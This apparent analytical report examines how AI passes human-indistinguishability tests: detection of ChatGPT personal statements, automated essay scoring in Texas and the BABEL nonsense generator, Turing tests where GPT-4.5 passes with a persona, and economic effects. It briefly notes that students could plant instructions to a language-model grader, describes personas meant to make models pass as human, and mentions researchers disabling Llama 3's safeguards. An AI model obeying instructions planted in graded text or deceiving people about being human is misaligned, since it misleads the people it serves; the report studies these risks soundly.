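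The surgeons' detection rate for ChatGPT statements is the lowest in the table, and Lum and colleagues say that ChatGPT deceived the surgeons 56% of the time. But the surgeons called only 12% of the real statements AI, so they were more than three times as likely to suspect a ChatGPT statement as a real one. Their d′, calculated from the pooled answers, was about twice that of the German lecturers, who caught more AI texts mainly because they were more inclined to call any text AI.

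### What a good grade shows

An exam tests a small part of what a student can do, and examiners use the result to predict the rest. A person who writes four clear answers on memory research can probably also discuss the subject and spot a flawed experiment, because people usually learn these things together. If a student pasted the question into GPT-4, the grade is no evidence of the student's knowledge. It is some evidence of what GPT-4 can do, but it doesn't show that the model could do everything else a psychology graduate can.

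Fluent prose used to be some evidence of understanding, because writing well about a subject normally requires it. In Lum's study, reviewers found no clear difference between ChatGPT and real applicants in organisation, articulation or command of English. They preferred the real statements for originality, career goals and reasons for choosing surgery, so the applicants' content was still better when the prose was similar. In Vaccaro's study, ChatGPT's statements used content from real applicants and scored higher than the applicants' own, which suggests that readers had been rewarding the prose itself.

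Ramos argues that readers should never have treated polish as a sign of merit, since richer applicants could always pay for editing. On this view, a personal statement is useful only for its checkable facts about what the applicant has done. The same reasoning applies to the high-school essay milestone, which depends on a grade. The Reading trial is good evidence that an AI could earn such grades by 2023, but a grade is weaker evidence of understanding when the author is a machine.

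### How universities responded

Universities moved many exams online in 2020 because of the pandemic, and some kept them there because they cost less and suited students who found it hard to come to campus. AI cheating gave them a reason to return to supervised exams, which Scarfe and colleagues call a simple way to deal with the problem. By mid-2024, Glasgow had brought them back for one course, according to MyJoyOnline. But supervision can't protect coursework, which students write over several weeks.

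According to SciTechDaily, the University of Reading said universities should leave behind "outmoded ideas of assessment" and test skills that students will need at work, including the use of AI. Scarfe and colleagues add that AI can easily complete many realistic tasks when students are unsupervised. The law firm Pinsent Masons cited a UNESCO survey, published before the trial, in which fewer than 10% of 450 institutions had policies or guidance on generative AI.

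Admissions offices have mostly kept personal statements and changed the rules for them. According to *STEM Gets Personal*, the Association of American Medical Colleges allowed applicants in 2024 to use AI for brainstorming, proofreading and editing, as long as the final statement reflected their own work and experience. In *Rethinking the personal statement in the AI era*, Cournoyea, Freeman and colleagues (2025) note that statements were already an inconsistent predictor of academic performance, and urge committees to reconsider the purpose of statements.

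*Fighting Fire with Fire* (2026) proposes laying a faint visual pattern over multiple-choice questions so that copying from AI leaves a trace. Students can read the question normally, but the pattern steers an AI assistant towards one particular wrong answer. One such answer could be an honest mistake, but many together are hard to explain that way.

Suppose an honest student picks the planted answer on 10% of questions and an AI assistant picks it on 60%. A teacher who flags anyone who picks it on at least eight of 20 questions would catch about 98% of students who copy everything and wrongly flag about four honest students in 10,000. The proposal's own calculations for 20 questions are similar, with at least 95% of copiers caught and fewer than eight false flags per 10,000.

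These rates hold only if the assistants keep behaving the same way and the student copies much of the assignment from an assistant the teacher has planned for. A student who typed the questions by hand would not copy the pattern, and one who copied only the few hardest answers would probably stay below the threshold.

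## When does a machine count as grading essays like a human?

By testing companies' standard, a machine grades essays like a human if its scores match a human marker's about as closely as a second marker's would. This test had written pass marks by 2012, a decade before ChatGPT. A pass shows that the machine can reproduce markers' scores on the kind of essays in the test, but not that it understands them. Several commercial graders have given high scores to meaningless essays written by a program. Texas nevertheless uses a machine to mark most written answers in its state exams, and it cut its scoring workforce by about two-thirds as a result.

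### Quadratic weighted kappa

The simplest measure of agreement is the share of essays that get the same score from both markers. It treats a one-point gap as seriously as a five-point gap, though, and gives credit for matches that happen by luck. The usual measure, quadratic weighted kappa (QWK), corrects both faults:

QWK = 1 − (Σ w × O) / (Σ w × E)

The sums run over every possible pair of scores, i from one marker and j from the other. O is the share of essays that received that pair, and E is the share expected if one marker's scores were randomly shuffled among the essays. The weight w is (i − j)² / (k − 1)², where k is the number of points on the scale, so a two-point gap counts four times as much as a one-point gap. Identical scores give a QWK of 1, and agreement no better than random shuffling gives 0.

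Suppose a human gives ten essays the scores 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 3, 3, 3, 4 and 4. A machine gives the same essays, in the same order, 1, 2, 2, 2, 3, 3, 3, 2, 4 and 3. The scores match on six essays and differ by one point on four, so the average squared gap is 0.4. If the machine's scores were shuffled at random, the gap would be 1.7 on average. Quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) is one minus the ratio of the actual gap to the shuffled one, which here is 1 − 0.4/1.7, or about 0.76.

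A second machine gives every essay a 3 without reading it. Its scores are within one point of the human's on eight of the ten essays, but its QWK is 0.

### The 2012 rules

Williamson, Xi and Breyer (2012) proposed guidelines for machine scoring in high-stakes tests, and testing programmes widely adopted three of their thresholds:

- the QWK or correlation between machine and human scores is at least 0.70
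- the machine's agreement with a human is less than 0.10 below the agreement between two humans
- the machine's average score is within 0.15 standard deviations of the human average

The first threshold is not very demanding. Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues (2023) explain in *Exploration of the Proportional Reduction in Mean-Squared Error for Evaluating Automated Scores* that a correlation of 0.70 means the machine accounts for roughly half of the variation in human scores. The third threshold also allows real harm. On a one-essay test with the pass mark at the average score, a shift of 0.15 standard deviations would change the result for about six students in 100.

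The second threshold compares the machine with a human baseline, but a machine can agree with a human marker more closely than another human does. Each marker has quirks, and a machine trained on many markers' scores can come close to their consensus. If two markers' scores correlate at 0.81, a machine that predicted the consensus perfectly would correlate at 0.90 with either of them. A judge could then identify the machine by its unusually high agreement with the human, much as Feigenbaum expected a program's brilliance to reveal that it was a machine.

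High agreement with individual markers doesn't guarantee a good prediction of the consensus. Casabianca and colleagues at the Educational Testing Service (ETS), a large American testing organisation, use a measure that is 1 when the machine predicts the consensus exactly and 0 when it does no better than giving every essay the average score. They report one test question on which the machine easily met the 2012 thresholds, with a QWK of 0.86 and almost no shift in the average, but scored only 0.25 on this measure.

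Williamson, Xi and Breyer wrote their guidelines for machines that complement human scoring, and agreement with human scores was only one of the five kinds of evidence they asked for. The others include how machine scores relate to independent measures of ability and how they affect different groups of students. The three agreement thresholds are easy to calculate, so a testing programme can meet them without answering these harder questions.

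### The Hewlett competition

In 2012 the William and Flora Hewlett Foundation funded a study in which Mark Shermis and Ben Hamner compared commercial scoring programs with human markers on student essays from six US states. Education Week (2012), which also received Hewlett funding, quoted their conclusion that automated scoring could produce "scores similar to human scores". Shermis (2014), in *State-Of-The-Art Automated Essay Scoring*, reported that the programs did well on five of seven measures and came close to human performance on the other two.

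The Hewlett Foundation also ran an open contest to reproduce the scores educators had given essays from state tests. A British particle physicist, a data analyst at the US National Weather Service and a German graduate student shared the $60,000 first prize. According to the foundation, nobody in the top three teams had a background in education. This suggests that a team could match educators' scores without knowing much about how to teach writing.

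The programs did worse when the content of an answer mattered more. In a follow-up contest on short answers, they could not yet match human graders, according to Getting Smart's *Hewlett Foundation Awards $100K to Winners of Short Answer Scoring Competition*.

Les Perelman of MIT argues in *Critique of Mark D. Shermis and Ben Hamner* (2024) that the study's data and methods do not support its claim about essays. He notes that half of the writing samples were one-paragraph responses instead of essays, which limits what the study can show about longer work. His main objection is that Shermis and Hamner never defined the writing ability that the scores were supposed to measure. Closer agreement between machine and human scores cannot answer this objection. If hurried markers reward length and neat paragraphs, a machine that does the same will agree with them closely, but both will be measuring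 the wrong thing.

### BABEL

Perelman then built a program, the BABEL Generator, to exploit the grading machines. Given a few keywords, it writes a grammatical but nonsensical essay full of rare words. For "snow" and "holidays", it produced the question "Why is holiday so boisterous to gluttony?" Perelman reports in *BABEL Generator* that this gibberish consistently scored high on every platform he tried. One was ETS's e-rater, which supplies one of the two scores on each essay in the GRE, an admissions test for graduate schools.

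*Developing an e-rater Advisory to Detect Babel-generated Essays* (Cahill, Chodorow and Flor, 2018) describes how e-rater counts features such as grammar errors, sentence variety, word length and unusual vocabulary, then combines them in a formula fitted to human scores. Students who write varied sentences with a large vocabulary also tend to argue better. BABEL generates essays that have these features without the good arguments, so the formula can score them highly.

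An agreement test can't reveal this weakness, because QWK measures agreement only on the essays in the sample, and a few gamed essays among them would barely lower it. Suppose a machine and a human reach a QWK of 0.80 on a six-point scale where scores have a standard deviation of one point. If one essay in every 1,000 were gibberish that the machine scored 6 and the human scored 1, QWK would fall only to 0.79. Finding the weakness requires testing the machine on essays written to fool it.

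In ETS's reply, Cahill, Chodorow and Flor, two of whom worked there, trained a detector that separated BABEL essays from genuine ones with 100% accuracy. It flagged only 76 of 434,656 essays from real tests, and human markers had already given all 76 the lowest score or declared them unscorable. The three researchers added that students were unlikely to write text as incoherent as BABEL's in an exam.

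Perelman answers in *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater* that the detector solves a problem that doesn't exist, because he built BABEL as a research tool and no student could use it during a test. His point was that students could put the same features into their own essays, even if their arguments were weak.

Both sides therefore agree that BABEL is no threat, but they disagree about milder tricks, on which the evidence is mixed. Cahill and colleagues describe a 2001 experiment in which experts tried to mislead e-rater and found it easier to get an undeserved high score than an undeserved low one. At the time, repeating the same paragraphs was enough to inflate a score. In a 2014 experiment, researchers replaced up to 5% of the words in GRE essays with longer, rarer synonyms, and between 80% and 90% of the scores stayed the same. ETS has evidently closed some gaps, but Cahill and colleagues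 accept that developers will almost certainly not think of every trick.

### Texas replaces most of its markers

The largest recent test of machine grading began because Texas added far more writing to its state exams, the State of Texas Assessments of Academic Readiness (STAAR). Starting in 2023, a new law capped multiple-choice questions at 75% of the points, and the redesigned exams had six to seven times as many open-ended questions as before. The state tried an automated scoring engine in December 2023 and used it for the main exams in spring 2024.

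Before the main exams, The Texas Tribune (2024) reported that the state had hired about 6,000 temporary markers in 2023 and would need fewer than 2,000 in 2024, saving $15–20 million a year. Two years later, the state told The Austin Chronicle that the number of markers had fallen by almost 10,000, from about 15,000, for a net saving of about $9.8 million. Both accounts imply about two-thirds fewer markers. There were about 15.8 million written answers in 2024, so the lower saving is about 62 cents per answer.

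The state's contractor first trains the engine on answers that people have scored, about 3,000 in the early version. The engine then scores every new answer. Humans rescore around a quarter of them: a random tenth, answers with unusual features, and answers the engine scored with low confidence. The human score counts in these cases. During the exam period, the contractor retrains the engine on the new human scores and runs it on all the answers again, so the engine still depends on human markers every year.

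Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration* applies the 2012 thresholds to the reading and writing exams. The results for a random sample of answers were:

| 2012 threshold | Result in Texas |
|---|---|
| QWK of at least 0.70 with human scores | 0.81 to 0.92 on essays |
| Less than 0.10 below agreement between two humans | 0.86 on short answers, against 0.82 between two humans |
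| Average within 0.15 standard deviations | Largest shift 0.13, on one third-grade question |

The engine did better than a second human would have, on both essays and short answers. Its results are slightly inflated because it had trained on nearly a quarter of these short answers. Still, it improves on the machines in the Hewlett contest, which did worse than humans on short answers.

The same figures show how loose the human standard is. Essays in eight grades received separate marks for ideas and for conventions such as spelling and grammar. On four of those 16 marks, agreement between two humans was only 0.67 to 0.69, which would have failed the 0.70 rule.

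An engine can also pass while making large errors on individual students' essays. The final mark for ideas runs from 0 to 6, and the engine was two or more points away from the human mark on 7% to 13% of essays, depending on the grade level. About one essay in ten received an automatic zero that no human checked, mostly because it had fewer than nine words or was largely copied text. The agreement figures exclude these essays.

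### Complaints and rescoring

School districts noticed a sharp rise in zeros. In Dallas, almost half the students got no points for their writing, NBC DFW reported in 2024. The state blamed a new scoring guide, under which students could attempt an answer and still get zero. For the December 2023 exams, it also pointed out that most students were retaking a test they had done badly on.

Five school districts sued, and 28 more joined them. In *Morath v. Pecos-Barstow-Toyah Independent School District* (2025), the Fifteenth Court of Appeals dismissed the case because the districts had offered no expert evidence against the scoring engine. The districts had pointed to tests that humans rescored higher, but the court held that rescoring shows whether the machine and a human agree, not necessarily which one is right.

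Texas schools made 2,758 requests to rescore STAAR reading exams in spring 2024, 21,620 the next year and 64,489 in 2026 (Menchaca, 2026, *STAAR rescoring requests from Texas schools triple in one year*). More than 13,300 of the 2026 requests, about 21%, led to higher scores.

The 21% is no sign that the engine marks harshly, because rescoring can only raise a score or leave it alone. The engine and the human gave the same mark for ideas to between 49% and 59% of the 2024 essays. If half of the mismatches favoured the student, humans would raise about 20% to 25% of randomly chosen essays, even if the engine were fair on average. Districts send in the tests that look too low, which should make the share raised higher still.

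Human markers also made many of the errors. Menchaca reports that people gave 42% of the scores that later rose, although they marked only about 28% of the reading answers in 2024. Their share of the errors may be higher because the engine passes them the hardest cases.

The third-grade results are harder to explain. The Dallas Morning News' *Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests* (2025) reports that 85% of the roughly 450 third-grade tests from Dallas received higher scores, nearly 40% of them by at least four points out of ten. Statewide, about 70% of third-grade requests succeeded. Chance disagreement can't produce these figures, so the first scores were probably too low, unless the rescorers were unusually generous.

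Rescoring also affects schools and districts. Seven students at one Dallas high school went from failing to passing their English exam, and The Austin Chronicle reports that rescoring in Arlington raised some schools' ratings from F to D. A district pays $50 for each rescored test unless the score improves. At that price, the roughly 51,000 unsuccessful requests in 2026 would have cost districts about $2.6 million, around a quarter of the state's reported net saving.

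Since December 2025, Texas has automatically sent essays to a human when the student is one point short of the next performance level, according to Texas Education Agency's *Automatic ECR Rescoring for Students One Point from the Next Performance Level*. This directs human attention to the scores where an error matters most. Texas Education Agency's *House Bill 8 Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) explains that a new exam will replace STAAR in 2027–28 and that the law will then require this rescoring. The new reading exam will contain one essay, where the 2024 exam had an essay and two short answers. (In September 2026 the state also raised about 27,200 students' scores after a review, but The Texas Tribune reports that the engine had not marked those answers.)

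### Language models as graders

The Texas engine learns to score particular questions from examples scored by humans, unlike a chatbot, whose language model can grade an essay from a written scoring guide alone. Grading without examples avoids the cost of collecting thousands of human scores, but it also leaves testers without the data they need to check the result.

Companies already sell AI graders to teachers. According to EdTech Chronicle's *CoGrader’s Texas STAAR AI Grader Scores Essays Within One Point* (2026), CoGrader announced in November 2026 that its grader was within one point of the official score on 98.3% of 1,764 Texas responses. This is the vendor's own figure, and its meaning depends on the scale. Texas marks its short answers out of one or two, so a program that always gave one point would be within a point on all of them. On a ten-point essay score, 98.3% would be remarkable.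 CoGrader says the state's raters gave the official scores, but in an ordinary batch of results the state's scoring engine would have supplied about three-quarters of them, so the comparison would be largely between two machines.

Agreement can also hide bias between groups of students. Suppose a grader marks a tenth of students half a standard deviation too low and everyone else slightly too high, so that the overall average doesn't change. The grader still passes the third threshold. To find this kind of bias, testers have to compare machine and human scores on the same answers within each group, as Texas did by sex, ethnicity, family income and whether students were still learning English. The Texas Tribune's *After six years of low scores for students learning English* (2024) describes teachers who blame the state's machine-scored English test for those results, but only a comparison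 with human scores could show whether the machine was responsible.

Many language models choose words partly at random, so they may give the same essay a 3 today and a 4 tomorrow. The Texas engine, by contrast, applies a fixed formula until its operators retrain it. A tester can measure the instability by grading every essay twice and calculating the QWK between the two runs. Averaging several runs reduces it. If repeated scores have a standard deviation of 0.6 points, the average of five runs has a standard deviation of about 0.27. Averaging does not reduce a consistent bias, since every run would share it. A vendor may also replace the underlying model during the school year, and the agreement measured on the old model would be weak evidence of how well the new one agrees with human graders.

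A language model would probably mark BABEL's essays down, because it can detect that their sentences don't fit together. But a student could write instructions to the model into an essay, a trick that would have been useless against e-rater. The 2012 thresholds would miss this, as they missed BABEL, because honest students write neither kind of essay.

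## How can a test be passed without the ability it is meant to show?

An AI system can pass as human by playing a character from whom judges expect little. It can also pass because the tester chose inattentive judges, a favourable sample of works or an easy question. Playing a character is usually deliberate gaming, as was Perelman's use of BABEL to win high scores for nonsense essays. A poor choice of judges or works is more often weak design, which can help the machine even when nobody wants it to pass. Testers can limit gaming by fixing the rules in advance and recruiting judges who will try to catch the machine. They can check for weak design by including a program that should fail, because the test is too easy if that program passes.

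### Eugene Goostman

The developers of Eugene Goostman, the chatbot that organisers said had passed the Turing test in 2014, gave it the character of a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy writing in English. A vague, ungrammatical answer to a judge's question about history was therefore poor evidence of a machine, because a boy of that age might have written the same thing in a foreign language.

Ten of 30 judges took the chatbot Eugene Goostman for a human. In three more recent experiments, people took ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, for a human 22% or 23% of the time. With 30 judges, the 95% interval around Goostman's rate runs from about 19% to 51%, so Goostman may have been no more convincing than ELIZA. This comparison is rough because the judges and formats differed.

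A fairer test would have compared the program with real Ukrainian 13-year-olds writing in English. A pass would then have shown that it could imitate such a child in a short chat. Turing wanted interrogators to be free to ask about almost any field of human endeavour, but a child can't usefully be questioned about most of them.

### GPT-4.5 with and without a character

In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) ran 1,023 games with 126 undergraduates and 158 people from Prolific, a website that recruits paid participants. In each game, an interrogator exchanged text messages with a person and an AI system at the same time for up to five minutes, then said which one they thought was human.

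The researchers told every language model that it was in a Turing test and had to convince the interrogator that it was human, and they gave it recent news and details of the game. They also told some models to adopt the persona of an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. The table shows how often interrogators picked the AI system as the human.

| AI system | Undergraduates | Prolific | Both groups |
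|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

Interrogators judged GPT-4.5 to be the human 36% of the time when it had no instructions to adopt a persona. Adding those instructions raised the rate to 73% without changing what the model knew or how well it could reason. GPT-4o did no better than a program from the 1960s, so these scores don't rank systems by general ability.

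The interrogators rarely tested ability, making small talk in 61% of games and asking about knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. The most accurate reasons they gave for their verdicts included a witness not knowing something any AI would know. GPT-4.5's persona therefore probably worked by hiding knowledge and polish, whereas Goostman's excused a lack of them. GPT-4.5's failure without the persona doesn't show that it was less competent than the undergraduates.

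Jones and Bergen argue that GPT-4.5's pass still counts even though the model needed a persona. They say that every AI system needs some instructions, that a model without any would admit to being an AI, and that developers could train the same behaviour into a model. This is a good argument that GPT-4.5 can imitate a person, but people had to work out which character would be convincing. Bergen, quoted in Neuroscience News' *Advanced AI Passes the Turing Test for the First Time*, suggests that the models may lack "the ability to figure out what it would take to appear human-like".

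Testers can distinguish these two abilities by publishing scores with and without the persona. They can also give the human witnesses the same instructions as the model. Jones and Bergen wonder whether people would have matched GPT-4.5 if they too had played an introverted 19-year-old who uses slang.

### Why 73% is not a perfect score

Interrogators would pick a perfect imitation of a random person as the human half the time. They picked GPT-4.5 with the persona 73% of the time, which means that they noticed a difference and drew the wrong conclusion from it, as Noll's viewers did with the Mondrian. Reversing every verdict would have made them right in 73% of those games, while their actual verdicts were right in 64% of the games without the persona. By this measure, the persona made GPT-4.5 easier to tell apart from people.

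Jones and Bergen reply to this objection that people differ too. If two humans competed, one might regularly seem more human because of personality or writing style, and an AI system could be like that person. This is a fair defence of the claim that GPT-4.5 falls within the human range, but nobody has shown how wide that range is. Every game had one human and one AI witness. Games with two human witnesses would show whether anyone wins 73% of the time against other people.

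One explanation for a high score in a Turing test is that interrogators compare each witness with their own idea of a human and of an AI. Some judged ELIZA, a simple 1960s chatbot, to be human because it seemed sarcastic or rude, which they didn't expect from an AI. People's ideas of humans and AIs change with experience, so a system that scores above 50% now may score lower later.

Scores were closer to 50% in a longer test. Jones and Bergen repeated the experiment with 205 people from Prolific and 15-minute tests. Interrogators picked GPT-5, with the same persona, as the human 59% of the time and Llama 56% of the time, against 17% for ELIZA. Llama had scored 65% with Prolific participants in five minutes, but a drop this large would happen by chance about one time in nine. GPT-5's score can't be compared directly with that of GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had withdrawn by then. Fifteen minutes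 is an eighth of the time each judge will have in the Kurzweil–Kapor bet.

### Forewarned, trained and experienced judges

In a 2026 study that Ramos reviewed, women chatted with either an AI chatbot or a human experimenter. Those who were told beforehand that their partner might be a chatbot identified it correctly 85% of the time, compared with 52% for those who were not. Those who were warned could ask revealing questions during the conversation, while the others could only think back over it afterwards.

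Unwarned judges may also have assumed they were talking to a person, so the 52% is weak evidence that the chatbot was hard to spot. The size of the gap is also very uncertain, because only 21 women took part. Even if each figure were based on 21 judges, the intervals would run from about 65% to 95% and from about 32% to 71%.

Short training has usually helped only a little. Clark, August and colleagues (2021), in *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, asked members of the public to tell human text from the output of GPT-3, a 2020 model. Untrained judges did no better than guessing. Detailed instructions, annotated examples and paired examples raised accuracy to 55% at most, and the gains were not significant across stories, news articles and recipes. The intelligence analysts who practised on images improved somewhat more.

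Long practice seems to help much more than a short lesson. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust detectors of AI-generated text* (Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer, 2025), five frequent users of AI for writing read 300 articles, and their majority vote was wrong about only one. If their errors were independent, each of them would need to be right about 93% of the time to produce this result. They may have learned from reading a lot of AI writing, but people who are good at noticing style may also be more likely to use AI for writing.

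The evidence from conversations is less clear. In *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?*, Jones and Bergen (2023) found that interrogators who knew more about language models, or had played more games, were more accurate. In their 2026 experiments, neither knowledge of language models nor frequent chatbot use consistently predicted accuracy. A whole article gives a practised reader far more text than a chat with a 300-character limit per message, and people who chat with AI may learn less about its prose than people who write with it.

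A test with untrained volunteers shows only whether untrained people can tell the system's work from human work. A tester who wants to claim that nobody can tell the difference should therefore recruit experienced users and let them practise on that system's work, with feedback, until their accuracy stops rising.

### What software noticed

*Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap* (Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues, *Nature Human Behaviour*, October 2026) is a much larger comparison of judges. The researchers collected answers from 636 people and 37 AI systems in six tasks, such as captioning pictures, holding conversations and naming objects. They then ran 72,191 tests with 1,916 human judges and 10 AI judges. In most tests, the judge saw one answer and said whether a person or a machine had given it.

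Most of the AI judges were simple classifiers trained on numerical summaries of labelled answers. The researchers tested them on answers not used in training. The table gives the accuracy in four tasks from *Can Machines Imitate Humans?*, a 2025 preprint. The first figure in each pair is the share of human answers that the judges recognised, and the second is the share of AI answers they recognised.

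| Task | Human judges | d′ | Trained software | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Captions for pictures | 67%, 46% | 0.3 | 72%, 83% | 1.5 |
| Conversations | 66%, 47% | 0.3 | 65%, 67% | 0.8 |
| Naming three objects in a picture | 53%, 63% | 0.4 | 90%, 72% | 1.9 |
| Eye movements over a picture | 63%, 50% | 0.3 | 79%, 80% | 1.6 |

The software judged conversations from single sentences, while people read the whole exchange. The caption classifier never saw the pictures, so it couldn't check whether the captions were right and must have relied on their wording. But Zhang and colleagues found no set of simple features, such as punctuation or sentence length, that separated people from machines across tasks.

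The clearest clue came from a task in which people and AI systems named the main colour of a picture. People gave a long tail of uncommon answers. Software could use this pattern to beat chance from the colour words alone, although human judges did better overall on this task. Someone who sees only one answer can't notice the pattern without knowing how often people and machines use that colour name.

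Human judges and software also responded to different things. In the conversation task, the older chatbot Blenderbot was the hardest system for people to spot and the easiest for software. When it talked to another AI system, people judged it human 67% of the time, compared with 64% for conversations between two people.

Much of the software's advantage came from training. When Zhang and colleagues gave it only as many examples as people had received with feedback, people did better than the software on captions and about equally well on conversations. The software kept its lead on object naming, eye movements and word associations. It also did worse on systems missing from its training data, falling slightly below human judges on conversations.

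An AI without this training may judge very poorly. Agarwal (2026) reports in *AI chatbots are so good at pretending to be human* that seven chatbots acting as judges caught only three AI participants in 98 tests. That figure alone doesn't measure their skill, because they may have called nearly everyone human. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, ChatGPT judged conversations poorly from instructions alone, but did fairly well after seeing one labelled example.

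If software can tell AI answers from human ones, the answers are not indistinguishable, but the machine may still have the ability being tested. In the preprint, systems with higher scores on standard measures of caption quality were not always better imitators. One captioning system, GIT, described pictures more accurately than another, BLIP, but BLIP passed as human more often. Similarly, a machine can be detected because it names colours differently from people, even if it doesn't see colour badly. A tester should use software to find differences, then decide whether they matter for the milestone.

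### When inattentive judges are the right ones

The objection to inattentive judges is weaker if a forecaster wants to know what will pass in ordinary life. Most people don't look for signs of a machine when they read a restaurant review or answer a stranger's message. The markers in the Reading trial were in much the same position when they let nearly all the AI exam scripts through. Jones told Neuroscience News that people should be much less confident that strangers they meet online are human.

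*Message Humanness as a Predictor of AI's Perception as Human* reports that 31 of 92 people who talked to HeartBot, a health chatbot, for an average of 13 minutes said afterward that they had been talking to a human. Those 31 rated its messages as more human than the others did. A forecaster who wants to know whether patients will accept such a service might learn more from these participants than from a panel of experts.

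This defence is sound for milestones about deception or commercial use. But it supports only the claim that people don't notice a difference, which is weaker than the claim that they can't detect one. The Taylor Swift milestone specifies experienced listeners who "can't distinguish" the songs, so its judges should be trying to tell them apart.

Testing inattentive judges is also difficult, because asking them whether a machine took part warns them. *A truly human interface* (2015) shows one way around this in an experiment with three older chatbots. The researchers told participants only that they would talk for ten minutes with another research participant. Some exchanged text, while others sat with a graduate student who spoke the chatbot's replies aloud. A tester using this design can count how many people suspect a machine before anyone mentions one.

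Ordinary audiences also include some attentive people, and listeners talk to one another. If only one listener in 1,000 can recognise an AI song, a song with a million listeners will still have about 1,000 who can. Suspicions about "Rubberz" spread this way, from fans who were paying attention to people who probably weren't. A test on isolated, inattentive listeners would therefore overestimate how long an AI song can pass as human after its release.

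### The best prompts, short extracts and weak rivals

Suppose an AI system writes a convincing song only once in 50 attempts. Someone who uses it to generate 200 songs and listens to them all has a 98% chance of finding at least one that is convincing. If the tester judges only that song, the system looks excellent, even though 98% of its songs would fail. Hand-picking had a similar effect on GPT-2's poems.

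Choosing the best prompt after a test can also exaggerate a system's ability, because the top score reflects luck as well as quality. If 20 prompts all had a true pass rate of 40% and each played 50 games, the best would score about 53% on average. In Jones and Bergen's 2023 test, the best GPT-4 prompt passed in 49.7% of games. For their 2026 experiments, they chose the models and persona in an exploratory study of seven models and five prompts, then tested them in new games. This removes the luck of selection, but the result still applies only to the best combination they tried, not to language models in general.

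The tester can keep people from selecting only the best works by fixing the system and its instructions, then taking a random sample of its output. If the milestone allows a person to choose the best of 100 generated songs, the human musicians should also be able to choose from their own drafts, and the tester should report how many attempts each side made.

Short extracts, like the passages in Chakrabarty and Dhillon's experiment, make it easier for a machine to pass because they hide repetition, contradictions and weak structure. But in Zhang and colleagues' tests, people who read finished conversations became only slightly more accurate as the conversations got longer. Length had a clearer effect when judges could ask their own questions. A tester should use the length the milestone requires, such as a whole song or novel, and also report judges' accuracy at several shorter lengths.

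A weak human baseline is a less obvious way to make the machine's task easier. Zhang and colleagues paid online workers to write captions of at least six words and told them not to start with "There is", use people's names, or describe what someone in the picture might be saying. These rules kept the captions comparable, but they probably also removed some of the variety and imagination that would have marked them as human, which made the AI systems' captions harder to tell apart from them.

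Using obscure works stops judges from recognising them, but some works are obscure because they aren't very good. A tester can avoid this by commissioning new work from people at the level specified in the milestone. Independent experts who don't know about the AI entries could then rate the human work to check that it reaches that level.

### Changing the question

In *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2024) had each interrogator talk to a single witness for five minutes and decide whether it was human. Interrogators judged GPT-4 to be human 54% of the time, ELIZA 22% and real people 67%. Because GPT-4 scored above 50%, Jones and Bergen called this the first robust demonstration that an AI system had passed an interactive test of this kind.

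GPT-4 would have failed if the pass mark had been the human score, a standard closer to Turing's original idea. Interrogators could tell GPT-4 from people slightly better than chance (d′ of about 0.34). GPT-4 passed the 50% mark because they also leaned towards answering "human". With the same d′ and no bias, they would have judged it human only about 43% of the time.

Jones and Bergen prefer the three-party test partly because it removes this habit. In three-party tests by other researchers, interrogators identified older language models more than 90% of the time.

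Letting judges ask questions can change the result even more. In Zhang and colleagues' preprint, people who read finished conversations were right about 57% of the time. In a live version, each judge questioned both a person and GPT-3.5, and judges identified them correctly every time, even when the human participants tried to imitate a machine.

The judges' perfect score partly reflects GPT-3.5's training as a polite assistant. It sometimes refused a question by saying it was an AI program, which would reveal any machine, however capable. Differences in the length and timing of replies may also have helped the judges. Zhang and colleagues repeated the live test with a version of Llama 3 whose safeguards they had disabled. Over 188 trials, judges were no longer perfect in conversations of up to eight exchanges, but they improved as the conversations went on. So a capable machine can also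 fail a weak test, and a forecaster should check why a system was caught before treating the failure as evidence that it lacks ability.

### Credit for a person's work

Many famous successes were partly the work of a person, including Allen's prize-winning picture, Shen Yang's prize-winning story and "Rubberz". They are much weaker evidence of what AI tools can do alone than of what people can achieve with them, because a skilled editor can fix a poor draft.

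Some interventions don't give the machine undeserved credit. Jones and Bergen, for example, delayed the AI's messages according to their length so that interrogators couldn't identify it by its speed. A computer can apply that rule without judging the quality of the messages. But a person who chooses the best paragraph or removes a false claim has to know what good work looks like, which is often the ability under test.

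To separate an editor's contribution from the AI's, testers can give the same editor unlabelled drafts by the AI and by ordinary writers, with equal time for each. If judges rate the finished pieces equally well, passing the test is not evidence that the AI's drafts were better than an ordinary writer's. If the pieces that began as AI drafts do much better, the AI's drafts account for some of the success. Having judges rate unedited AI drafts as well would show how much the editor added.

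## Did passing these tests predict economic impact?

Passing an indistinguishability test has been a poor predictor of economic impact. Freelance jobs in writing and design declined after ChatGPT and the image generators reached the public in 2022, although artists could still pick out most AI pictures two years later. By 2025, listeners struggled to recognise AI-generated songs, but those songs make up at most 3% of listening on the streaming service Deezer, and most of that listening is fraudulent.

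Forecasters ask what happens after an AI system passes a test, but economists have estimated the effects of a company releasing a product, which is also a slightly different question.

### Six kinds of work

The table gives the earliest reasonably sound test that AI passed, or came closest to passing, in each field.

| Work | Test | What happened to work and income | When the impact came |
|---|---|---|---|
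| Illustration | Autumn 2024: the public got 60% right on chosen pictures, and professional artists 66% | Freelance design jobs and artists' uploads fell from 2022 | Before |
| Commercial writing | 2021: untrained readers did no better than guessing on GPT-3's articles and recipes | Freelance writing jobs fell from late 2022 | After |
| Music | 2025: listeners who chose one song from a random pair were right 53% of the time | AI tracks fill about half of Deezer's uploads, but industry revenue is at a record | Not at all so far, in total revenue |
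| Fiction | 2025: trained writers preferred a fine-tuned model's short passages to other writers' | No separate estimate for novelists | Unknown |
| Student essays | Summer 2023: markers at Reading flagged four of 63 AI scripts | Some universities returned to supervised exams | After, though students earn nothing from essays |
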